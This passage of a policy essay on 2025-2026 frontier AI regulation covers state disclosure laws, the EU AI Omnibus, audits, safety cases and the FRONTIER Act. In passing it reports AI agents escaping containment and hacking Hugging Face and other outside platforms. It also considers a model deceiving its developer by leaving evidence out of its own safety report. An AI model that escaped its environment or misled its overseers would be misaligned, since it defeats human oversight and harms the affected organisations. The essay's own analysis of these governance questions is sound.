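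Critics also had few frontier AI laws to call empty. Newsom wouldn't sign SB 53 for another three months, and RAISE was waiting for Hochul's decision. The state laws that mattered most to senators dealt with other problems. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* says Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect state laws on child safety and privacy. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) lists deepfake videos, jobs and states' rights among the Republican dissenters' concerns.

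The 99-1 margin makes the moratorium look less popular than it was. Blackburn and Cruz had agreed on a compromise that would have lasted five years and exempted some laws, but it collapsed during the final night of voting. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina then voted to keep the moratorium, so Cruz must have voted to remove it. Many of the 99 may have done so because they thought it would fail anyway. The moratorium also had strong support outside the Senate. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) calls it the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, and says that two White House technology advisers backed it.

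Safety advocates were on the winning side. PBS reports that they joined state and local lawmakers in calling the moratorium a gift to an industry that wanted to avoid accountability, and most Republican governors opposed it too. The advocates defended the states' power to make AI laws, whatever they thought of particular ones. This episode counts against the third claim, but only slightly, because the governors' opposition probably mattered more to Republican senators than anything a safety group said.

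### The EU's delay and the word "simplification"

The European Union did deregulate. The Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and Parliament adopted it on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). It took effect on July 27 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

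The Omnibus mainly postpones the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a loan. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for systems of this kind now start on December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product gets a one-year delay, to August 2028. The Omnibus also narrows the act by easing some duties for certain categories of business. But it adds to the act too: it bans AI that makes fake nude images of people without their consent and gives the European AI Office a larger enforcement role.

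The Omnibus did not postpone the rules for frontier models, which have applied since August 2025 (CMS, 2026). According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the AI Office gained its full enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. Europe's rules for the most capable models therefore became stricter in practice less than a week after the Omnibus took effect. The rules it did postpone are in other parts of the act, so the Omnibus was not a retreat on frontier safety.

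The official language is about burden. The main argument for the law is in the title of the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) also lists "burden reduction" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness" among the phrases used around it. Of the four complaints, this language matches the one about waste. Simplifying a duty implies that companies could achieve the same thing with less work, which assumes that the duty achieves something. Reed and colleagues did make the tick-box complaint about the act, but nothing shows that their paper influenced the vote.

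The EU also gave a practical reason for the delay. The AI Act relies on technical standards that describe how companies can meet each duty, and those standards weren't finished. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Parliament supported the postponement so that guidance and standards would be ready first. The original deadline was August 2, 2026, so legislators had to act quickly or let the duties begin without the standards.

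This reason is partly convincing. A company that has to test its software for accuracy without an agreed method may well produce a meaningless document, so a delay could prevent some box-ticking. Parliament also wrote fixed dates into the law, so the duties are due to begin whether or not the standards are ready. But missing standards can't explain why some businesses got easier duties. Competitiveness seems the more likely reason.

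Critics attacked the Omnibus both for weakening the rules and for changing too little. An officer of the campaign group Finance Watch told Euronews (2025) that the proposal amounted to "deregulate to accelerate", and warned that a biased model could deny people loans without their knowledge. Raposo thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", because the same duties will still take effect later. Her futility argument against deregulation illustrates Sunstein's point that this kind of rhetoric isn't exclusive to any political side.

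### Disclosure laws that led to stronger ones

Calling disclosure empty does not seem to have badly damaged it, since disclosure requirements spread from California to New York and Illinois within ten months of Newsom's signature. Each new law contained something the previous one lacked, and Illinois added the kind of compliance audit that California had deleted.

If the shared criticism were a strong force for deregulation, it would probably have succeeded in Illinois. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) say in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the state acted despite strong opposition from the Trump administration, and the NYU Stern Center describes a fierce technology lobby. The bill still passed the House by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk. Safety advocates' complaint that nobody checks what developers write may have helped the bill, since an audit directly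 addresses it. If so, the criticism strengthened a law. MultiState had correctly predicted that advocates would push states to add an audit, but that doesn't show who persuaded the legislators.

State laws have become stronger since SB 53 but remain weaker than the earlier bills that failed. SB 1047 and the RAISE bill of June 2025 would both have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and no state has enacted such a ban. Legislators have been willing to require more reporting and more checks on those reports, but governors have twice refused to let the state forbid a release. The third claim could still be true in a modest form if disclosure laws would have spread faster or gone further without the criticism. However, the provisions that failed suggest that the main obstacle was opposition to binding limits.

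### How far the evidence supports each claim

The record gives no direct support to the first claim. No industry letter or official statement from these episodes has turned up that quotes a safety advocate calling a rule paperwork. One may exist, since trade groups write many letters and much lobbying is private, but a lobbyist with such a quotation would have every reason to make it public. The record does show companies, including Anthropic, saying that the science of testing is immature. That argument, which safety researchers helped establish, has plainly been useful to opponents of binding rules.

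The second claim has weak support. The complaint about needless paperwork reached Senator Wiener's office before SB 53 lost its audit requirement, and Hochul objected to "broad compliance obligations". In Europe the complaint about waste was part of the official case for deregulation. But no official in any of these places said that a rule should go because companies could satisfy it without becoming safer. Officials who want to weaken a rule may avoid that argument because it invites the question of why they don't strengthen the rule instead.

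Nothing in the record establishes that the shared criticism helped deregulation, and other explanations account for most of what happened. Lobbying fits the changes in New York best, since the companies asked for a particular text and largely got it, but the wish to avoid differing state laws also fits. Political spending may also have helped. Transformer reports that in August 2025 Meta launched one super PAC, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums, and Andreessen Horowitz and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman backed another. These committees came too late to explain the 2024 veto, but they were active before legislators finished SB 53 and rewrote RAISE. Competition with China was central to the case for the moratorium, but the moratorium failed. Unfinished standards explain much of the European delay.

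These explanations don't completely rule out a contribution from safety advocates, whose criticism could have given lobbyists and officials arguments for deregulation. But industry was already complaining about paperwork on its own and would have continued without their help.

The evidence also comes from cases where advocates mostly defended the rules they criticized. Many campaigned for SB 1047, safety groups saw SB 53 as a victory according to Tran, and advocates fought the moratorium. Their criticism might do more damage if it led them to stay silent while a legislature decided whether to keep a weak law. The federal drafts of 2026 could test this, because an advocate who has called the state laws empty would have to explain why Congress shouldn't override them.

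## Defending disclosure and making it cheaper

Some defenders of these laws accept that the laws mostly produce documents, but argue that the documents are worth having. In their view, officials can't write a good safety standard without information that only developers hold, so a law that makes developers share it has to come first. California's legislature reasoned this way, finding that a "robust and transparent evidence environment" can protect consumers while drawing on the industry's expertise (reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53*, 2025).

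### Why disclosure would come first

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. The three AI researchers were answering people who wanted legislators to wait for better evidence, including Governor Newsom in his veto of SB 1047.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring nutrition facts on the label is a process rule. A legislature that doesn't know which ingredient makes people ill has a reason to delay a ban, because it might ban the wrong one. But it also has a reason to require labels, which would help researchers find out what the sick people ate. They conclude that scientific uncertainty sometimes justifies delaying substantive rules but is a reason to pass process rules sooner.

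Waiting wouldn't resolve the uncertainty, they argue, because companies choose what to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind them. A good safety record can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made engineers more willing to neglect warnings.

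Casper and colleagues list 15 policies that would produce evidence, such as registering models, documenting security and reporting incidents. By their count, the EU had nine fully in place in February 2025 and the United States had one, a government AI institute. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors, which SB 1047 would have allowed.

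They expect companies to object to the cost, and reply that documentation is generally much cheaper than complying with substantive rules. The leading developers had also already promised to do the most burdensome items on the list. The reply fits Rinehart's low estimate of the staff time New York's bill would have required, but like that estimate, it leaves out the cost of delay. The comparison also won't persuade a critic who wants neither documentation requirements nor substantive rules.

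Companies may also fear that the information they disclose will be used to justify stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues accept that regulation can expand this way, but answer that any later rule would pass because the evidence had persuaded legislators, and that a democracy shouldn't be protected from information about the products its citizens use.

Their argument also applies to the worry that plaintiffs will use a company's documents against it. Lawyers already advise engineers not to put dangers in writing, so a company with no duty to keep records can protect itself by keeping few. A legal duty removes that option. If courts and the public can then compare developers' records, each developer has a reason not to look more careless than its rivals. Casper and colleagues stress that this works only if outsiders scrutinize the documents. Even then, the law can't easily ensure that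 the reports it requires are frank.

The economist Roland Fryer doubts that such mandates produce any evidence. In a Wall Street Journal column summarized by aritang, he argued that current AI rules generate paperwork but "zero information revelation", because regulators can't observe how risky each firm is. A careless developer can file a page stating that its risks are low as easily as a careful one can, so a reader can't tell from the page which developer is careful.

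A filing helps distinguish safe companies from unsafe ones only if lying in it has serious consequences. SB 53's fine for a false statement is at most $1 million, while admitting a danger could delay a valuable model and cost the company far more. A filing still has some value as evidence, because a company that lies also risks exposure by a whistleblower, a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. But that value depends heavily on whether anyone can catch a false claim.

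### How a published claim becomes checkable

The Carnegie study of "trust but verify", which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues published in November 2026, gives public bodies the job of verifying companies' claims about the risks and about how well their safety practices work. The study's case for gathering evidence is stronger than it was when SB 53 passed, because models have since exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Some of the study's contributors helped design the approach, so it is better read as advice from supporters than as a neutral verdict.

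SB 53 does much more for disclosure than for verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the law has no systematic way to check whether a company keeps its commitments, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles for governing AI and found only "partial or vague alignment". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that California's early choices, including the level of detail in frameworks and the handling of incident reports, will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

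Detail matters because a vague claim is almost impossible to disprove. A developer might write that it "tests models for dangerous biological capabilities before release". It could instead write that five outside biologists will each spend 100 hours trying to get the model's help with ten dangerous tasks, and that it will hold back the model if they succeed at more than two. An official could then ask for the biologists' names and results, and an employee who knew they had spent only 20 hours could tell that the company had broken its promise.

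Legislators moved SB 53 some way in this direction. An earlier California Assembly analysis describes amendments that required developers to include capability thresholds in both their safety protocols and their transparency reports, disclose when a model exceeded one, and document what they did in response. But the final law still lets each developer choose its own thresholds. Very specific reports could also help an attacker, so Casper and colleagues would give the public a redacted version and the authorities the full one.

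Officials also need reports they can compare. If one company measures hacking ability by asking a model to break into a small practice network and another uses multiple-choice questions, nobody can tell from the scores which model is more dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that some parts of OpenAI's proposed federal law, including comparable transparency reports, depend on steps the proposal doesn't mention.

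SB 53's threshold for reporting incidents has already caused trouble. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The state said the incident didn't meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures somebody, so a law meant to gather evidence didn't require a report on one of the year's most informative events.

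California could lower the threshold to cover any escape from a test environment that reaches another organization's computers. It would then receive more reports, and the Office of Emergency Services would have to decide quickly which ones were urgent. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* says the law "suddenly makes" the office an important governing body for frontier AI. The office needs staff who can tell a thorough test from a weak one. Federal meat inspectors were in the plants all the time and still couldn't judge the plants' safety plans. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues likewise say that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Outside auditors could supply some of that expertise.

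### Letting AI do the compliance work

A rule is easier to defend if it costs less. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) predict that AI systems will do much of the work that AI rules require. They agree on this even though they place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over regulation in general.

They predict that AI agents could file transparency reports, follow changes in the law, turn new requirements into company procedures, train employees and answer regulators' letters. The agents could also do technical work, such as running safety tests, attacking another model to find its weaknesses, watching for security incidents and helping to explain how a model reaches its decisions. Some developers already use AI to attack their own models to find weaknesses. If a given level of safety assurance costs less each year, a rule that was too expensive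 when a legislature first considered it may later become worthwhile.

Some costs would remain. An AI agent can't guard the door of a data center, and some tests need human experts because they measure what a person can do with the model. If a law made developers wait six months before releasing a model's weights, automation wouldn't reduce the cost of the delay. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore expect a smaller drop in costs than the law professor Paul Ohm, who thinks they will fall close to zero.

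Since a legislature could pass an expensive rule on the strength of a prediction that turns out wrong, they propose an "automatability trigger", which keeps a rule from taking effect until a tool exists that makes compliance cheap. Their example is a law against exporting, without permission, the weights of a model that cost more than $10 million to train and that makes an untrained person 50 percent more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halves the cost of doing so. Testing for this now relies heavily on human experts, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. The law would start one month after the Secretary of Commerce found a tool that met these conditions:

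- It wrongly flags no more than 1 percent of harmless models and misses no more than 1 percent of dangerous ones.
- It costs no more than $10,000 per model and is available to every company on fair terms.
- It produces a summary that a person can easily review.

The numbers are only illustrative, but the accuracy condition would be hard to meet. To be 95 percent confident that a tool misses fewer than 1 percent of dangerous models, testers would need to see it catch all of about 300 models known to be dangerous. Few such models exist, and building hundreds of them for the test would itself be dangerous. Even an accurate tool would raise many false alarms if dangerous models were rare. If ten of 1,000 models were dangerous, it would flag about ten dangerous models and ten harmless ones.

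O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the danger could arise before the tool exists, in which case the trigger would leave people unprotected. They also warn that someone could use the tool to train a model to be better at engineering pathogens. They expect a trigger to encourage companies to build compliance tools, because the tools would then have a market. That may be true of independent companies, but the large developers best able to build the tool might prefer not to, since the rule would bind them as soon as the tool worked.

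O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest rewarding companies that properly use an approved tool. A regulator might inspect them less often or presume that they had complied. A statute could even treat proper use as conclusive proof of reasonable care, which would block negligence lawsuits. They would deny this protection to a company that gave the tool false or incomplete information. But a presumption that a victim can challenge is much safer, because conclusive proof would write into law the habit that Edelman found among judges, who accepted an employer's procedure without asking whether it worked.

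### Automated reports and the four complaints

Automation would reduce the waste critics complain about, though it would save little on existing paperwork. By Rinehart's estimates for New York's bill, an AI that did nine-tenths of the work after the first year would save each developer about $50,000 to $290,000 a year, a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million. Automation could save much more on pre-release tests, or when a slow report is delaying a valuable model. A trigger therefore makes more sense for an expensive testing duty than for a duty to publish a framework.

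Automation best addresses the complaint that disclosure diverts effort from other work, since a researcher can run more tests if an agent drafts the quarterly summary from existing results. But the company is still liable for false statements, so someone who knows the model has to check the draft. Checking a long, fluent document for a subtle mistake may take that person longer than writing a short one themselves.

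Automation could make disclosures emptier. Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 safeguards was useful partly because writing it showed people where the safeguards were weak. If an agent turns last year's report into this year's, nobody has to look for weaknesses. The result is better if the agent looks for them itself. A sensor that records a restaurant's fridge temperature every minute is better than the cook's log, but a program that fills in plausible temperatures is worse than no log. Regulators should therefore ask what the AI measured as well as what it wrote.

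Using AI to write disclosures also makes it easy to produce more than anyone can read. O'Keefe and Frazier think regulators could use AI too, to analyze what companies send and answer their questions almost immediately. With California's quarterly summaries, for example, AI might be good at flagging the one that differs from the other thirty-nine. But the disclosure requirement achieves nothing if a company's model writes the summary, the state's model files it, and no person at either end learns anything. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that automating government work carries risks and say people should keep many of these tasks.

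If a frontier developer uses its newest model to assess that same model, the most serious risk is false assurance. A model capable of deceiving its developer could leave the evidence out of the report, and a legislator reading it would have no way to know. It is safer for the model under assessment to play no part in running the tests or writing the report, and for a person to check the underlying results.

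### The light-touch defense

Politicians defend disclosure by saying that it requires little. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 53, presented it as a "transparency requirement" built on "trust, but verify" in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Companies that already published the required information in system cards would count as complying with that part of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The sponsor of New York's bill likewise said that most AI companies would have to change little.

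This defense won support that a stricter bill probably wouldn't have. The Reason Foundation likes SB 53 because it uses disclosure and incident reports instead of "rigid technical requirements or pre-deployment approvals". *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks that includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

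But if companies already do what SB 53 requires, a critic can fairly ask why the state needs the law. Safety advocates may hear the same defense as an admission that the law is empty. Newsom, who signed it, said that it "does a little, not enough", and Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes this remark to argue against using the law as a federal standard. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened the law after technology companies lobbied them. According to Pho, Wiener himself said after the Hugging Face hack that choosing the narrower law over SB 1047 had been a mistake.

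The best reply is that the law stops companies from abandoning good practices later. A restaurant may keep a temperature log for years, then drop it when a cheaper rival opens across the street. A rule requiring the log makes no difference until the restaurant wants to stop keeping it. Anthropic used this argument when it endorsed SB 53. In a report for AEI, John Bailey also credits mandated transparency with holding developers to their safety commitments. The law also applies to companies that never adopted such practices.

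SB 53 only partly supports this reply. A large developer can no longer stop publishing a framework or quietly ignore the one it has. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the law also forbids large developers, but not smaller ones, to mislead people about whether they comply with their frameworks. But a developer can still replace a strict threshold with a loose one if it does so openly, as Anthropic did when it dropped its voluntary promise to pause.

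This kind of benefit is hard to detect, because if no company abandons its practices, supporters can say the law worked and critics can say it was unnecessary. Researchers could learn more by comparing the disclosures that SB 53 requires with those that companies make voluntarily. If competition led companies to cut the voluntary disclosures while the required ones stayed as detailed as before, the law would probably be the reason. If both shrank, critics who call the law empty would have a better case.

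Calling a law light-touch can also make it harder to strengthen. Georgetown's Massive Data Institute wants disclosure laws to be a beginning "rather than a ceiling", but a company that accepted SB 53 because it required little may feel misled if California soon requires more, as it may. In November 2026, Moses (2026) wrote in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that nothing yet set a substantive standard for releasing a model. The next day the state published recommendations, which are not law, that it set baseline standards instead of leaving them to companies, require independent testing and expand incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

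The record doesn't show that SB 53's documents did much to prompt the recommendations. The governor's office pointed to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, and the state had already said that the best-known of them fell below the law's reporting threshold. The recommendations are therefore a weak example for supporters of disclosure, who could cite them as proof that evidence leads to better rules, and for opponents, who could cite them as proof of the slippery slope.

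## Audits, safety cases and release standards

Many people who agree that SB 53's documents can lack substance want someone assigned to judge them. They have proposed outside audits, safety cases and release standards, which differ in how much a developer has to prove and what happens when it can't. A company could treat any of these as another form to fill in.

| | Compliance audit | Adequacy audit | Safety case | Release standard |
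|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer provides | Its safety framework and records | The same, plus evidence that its safeguards work | An argument that one model is safe enough | A model to test, or test results |
| Who judges | An outside auditor | An outside body with technical experts | An independent reviewer, then whoever decides on release | A government agency, perhaps using outside testers |
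| The test | Did the company follow its framework? | Does the framework keep the risk low enough? | Does the evidence support the argument? | Is the risk below a legal limit? |
| What follows from failure | A critical report, and perhaps a fine | Repairs | Delay until the argument holds | No release |
| How it becomes box-ticking | The company promises little and keeps its promise | The assessor reads documents and never tests the safeguards | The writers start from the conclusion | The developer trains the model to pass |

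### Two kinds of audit

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether a developer followed its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework is good enough to control the risk. A restaurant that promises to keep its chicken at 50°F, and does, passes a compliance review but should fail an adequacy review, because 50°F is too warm to store chicken safely.

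The audits that Illinois will require are compliance reviews, and New York's final law requires no audit at all.

A compliance review could have settled part of the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI judged that the model couldn't work independently for long periods. Outsiders had to take this on trust, but an auditor with access to OpenAI's tests could have checked it. The auditor would still have had to interpret an ambiguous sentence, and couldn't have faulted OpenAI for promising too little.

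Homewood and colleagues suggest that a reviewer could turn the company's framework into a list of specific controls and check each one. If the company has to agree to the list in advance, it must decide what the framework's vague sentences mean before a valuable release depends on the answer.

Supporters of reviews expect them to make companies follow their frameworks more closely, partly because employees tend to do better work when they know they will be audited. Staff sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they haven't raised with senior managers, though others may censor themselves. Some developers decide how much risk to accept partly by looking at what competitors have released, so proof that a competitor keeps its promises could also ease the pressure to rush. Most of the evidence for these benefits comes from other industries.

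The value of a review depends largely on what the reviewer sees. In the most basic version that Homewood and colleagues describe, a large accounting firm studies public documents and organization charts, and the company announces that a review took place but doesn't hold any release for the result. In the most thorough version, accountants and technical experts read internal reports, interview staff and examine the company's code, and the company can't make certain decisions until it complies in key areas. If a law required "an independent review" without specifying what kind, a company could buy the basic version and advertise it as proof of safety.

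### Who pays the auditor, and what the auditor sees

A federal bill has much more detailed audit rules. It began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated in June 2026. Roll Call put the draft at 269 pages, and it covered subjects from workforce training to international standards, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum. Seven weeks later, the two representatives and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post.

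The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an annual compliance audit of any frontier developer that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. That would cover a heavily funded lab with too little revenue to reach California's $500 million threshold.

Under the bill, the developer would choose and pay its auditor. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the findings. These rules would prevent a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor would still know that it might lose next year's contract over a harsh one. Officials could remove that pressure by assigning auditors and billing the developers. This wouldn't be a large step, because the bill already charges developers for registering them.

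The auditor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The developer could require the auditor to read the records on its premises, and could restrict note-taking and copying. It has good reason to be careful, since someone who learns how a company protects its models also learns where the protection is weak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found outside parties had caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. But an auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to compare what an engineer said with a log from a few days later.

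The auditor would report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework and explain any important departures. The developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Each violation of the bill's reporting and audit rules could cost up to $1 million a day, whereas SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

The bill also addresses the advocates' complaint that a developer can write a weak framework and follow it. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and would then review them every year. The bill doesn't specify how demanding the minimum should be, so the official could set a limit on risk or could require only a paragraph on each of the required topics.

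The Under Secretary could also raise, but not lower, the thresholds that determine which companies and models the law covers. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

### Licensing the people who judge

The largest developers, defined as companies that over three years had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI, would also face an adequacy review under the FRONTIER Act. Each would have to hire an "independent verification organization", an outside body with a federal license to assess whether the company's framework and safeguards are good enough. The review would include models the company uses only internally. The organization would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer couldn't soften the final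 report before officials saw it.

The assessor would have a strong reason not to be lenient with its client. If a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, the Under Secretary would have to revoke the assessor's license, unless the assessor could show that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. An assessor would therefore want to record every doubt. That is safer than saying nothing, but readers of a report with 200 recommendations could miss the three that matter.

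The test is surprisingly permissive. Protection is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model will bring $50 billion of benefits in a year and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone kill a million people. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure American agencies use, the expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes easily.

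It would be better to compare releasing the model now with releasing it six months later with stronger safeguards. The delay might sacrifice $25 billion of benefits to remove $10 billion of expected harm, in which case releasing it now would still be better. Or a filter that takes two weeks to build might remove most of the danger for less than $2 billion in lost benefits. The bill's definition doesn't clearly require this comparison, but the Under Secretary could require it in the minimum rules for assessments.

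An unfavorable review wouldn't automatically stop a release. The assessor would recommend fixes, and the Under Secretary's regulations would determine when a developer had to make them. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

These reviews might never begin. A developer would have to hire an assessor within a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. To get a license, an applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for, or receive money from, the companies that build them. It's possible that nobody would qualify if the Under Secretary applied the conditions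 strictly, but relaxing them would make the license less meaningful. The bill's sponsors seem aware of the problem, since they would have Congress's auditors report every year on the assessors' independence.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed two bills in September. SB 813 sets criteria for designating verification organizations, which can assess AI systems and models (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from conducting the audits the law covers. Both laws define such an audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This is mostly a compliance review, so the laws may improve the auditors without requiring them to assess whether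 a model is safe.

### A safety case for one claim

An auditor starts from a company's rules, while the writer of a safety case starts from a particular model and must argue that it is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four parts of a safety case: the scope in which it holds, the objective it claims to meet, the argument, and the evidence. The reader should assume the model is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. The developer therefore has to explain why its test results make the risk acceptable, not just say that it ran the best available tests.

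In a safety case, the developer also has to justify its framework. If the framework sets a threshold below which a model is considered safe to release, the developer must explain why that threshold is low enough, whereas a compliance auditor takes the threshold as given.

A short case about biological weapons might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Part | What the developer writes | What a reviewer might ask |
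|---|---|---|
| Scope | The public can use the model through our website, with filters on, for six months | Do partner companies' products have the same filters? |
| Objective | The model doesn't make an amateur meaningfully more likely to succeed | How large an increase would be "meaningful"? |
| Argument | The model adds little to what people can find online, and the filters block most dangerous questions anyway | Does the case still hold if one of these claims is wrong? |
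| Evidence | In a trial, 5 of 50 amateurs with the model completed a difficult laboratory task, against 4 of 50 with only a search engine. Testers spent 200 hours failing to get past the filters | Could the trial have missed a large effect? Would a real attacker give up after 200 hours? |

The reviewer should challenge the trial. Its success rates were 10 percent with the model and 8 percent without it, but with so few people, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 percentage points. The result is therefore consistent with the model raising an amateur's chance from 8 percent to about 21 percent. The developer would need about 3,200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of two points. An honest writer would say that the trial rules out a very large effect but not a moderate one, and would then have to rely on the filters.

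Buhl and colleagues' own sketch sets a much stricter objective. The chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million per year. The model in the earlier example passed the FRONTIER Act's test, but its one-in-a-thousand chance of an even worse disaster is ten thousand times this limit. Nobody could confirm by observation that a model meets the stricter limit, because it would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event to be 95 percent confident that the rate was that low.

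A developer would have to reach the number by combining estimates, perhaps multiplying the chance that someone attempts an attack by the chance that the filters fail and the chance that the model's help is decisive. If each estimate is a guess, a writer who wants to pass can lower each one slightly until the product falls below the limit. Buhl and colleagues present their sketch only as an illustration and acknowledge that the methods are at an early stage. A less precise objective that a reviewer could test might protect people better.

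A safety case also needs an expiry date, because people find new ways to use a model after its release and the case soon becomes inaccurate. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvements in prompts and in the software people connect to the model. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

Companies in nuclear power and aviation have written safety cases for decades. Engineers adopted them after a series of accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics argued that following fixed design rules didn't make companies think hard enough about safety. Safety cases were partly a response to box-ticking, but the Nimrod safety case shows that they can become a box-ticking exercise themselves. Buhl and colleagues say there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. Critics worry that safety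 cases are so hard to write and review well that they give false assurance.

One safeguard would be to pay a second team to argue from the same evidence that the model is dangerous. The official who decides would then read two documents written by people with opposite goals. A company could hire a weak opponent, so the official should choose the team.

### Emergency brakes and release standards

Several of the year's federal proposals would mainly create emergency powers, which apply once somebody has found a danger, rather than release standards, which apply before the public gets a model. Supporters and headlines still describe them as ways to stop unsafe AI.

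Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewing it would require a fresh finding. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. A separate bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports.

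The Secretary would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent, so these powers would do little when tests can't settle how dangerous a model is, as happened with Anthropic's model and biological weapons. An emergency order may also come too late if the developer has published the model's weights, because people will already have copies.

Senators have discussed something closer to a release standard. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarizes a Reuters report from September about a draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The draft would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state laws. Cruz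 had led the Senate effort to stop states from regulating AI a year earlier.

The senators hadn't agreed how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Who runs the tests matters because a developer that tests its own model decides how thorough the testing is. The draft's duty of care could also be weak by itself, since a company can design a product "with the goal" of preventing a disaster and still design it badly.

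| Proposal in 2026 | Who checks | Power to stop a model | Effect on state laws | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Outside auditors, and licensed assessors for the largest developers | Federal emergency orders | Overrides those on frontier safety | In committee in September |
| Senate draft, September | In dispute | Government can block release | Overrides them | No public text in mid-September |
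| SAFE AI Act, November | Outside reviewers | Federal emergency authority | States can go further | Outline |
| California's recommendations, November | Independent testers at every stage | State emergency shutdown | Would strengthen California's | Not yet law |

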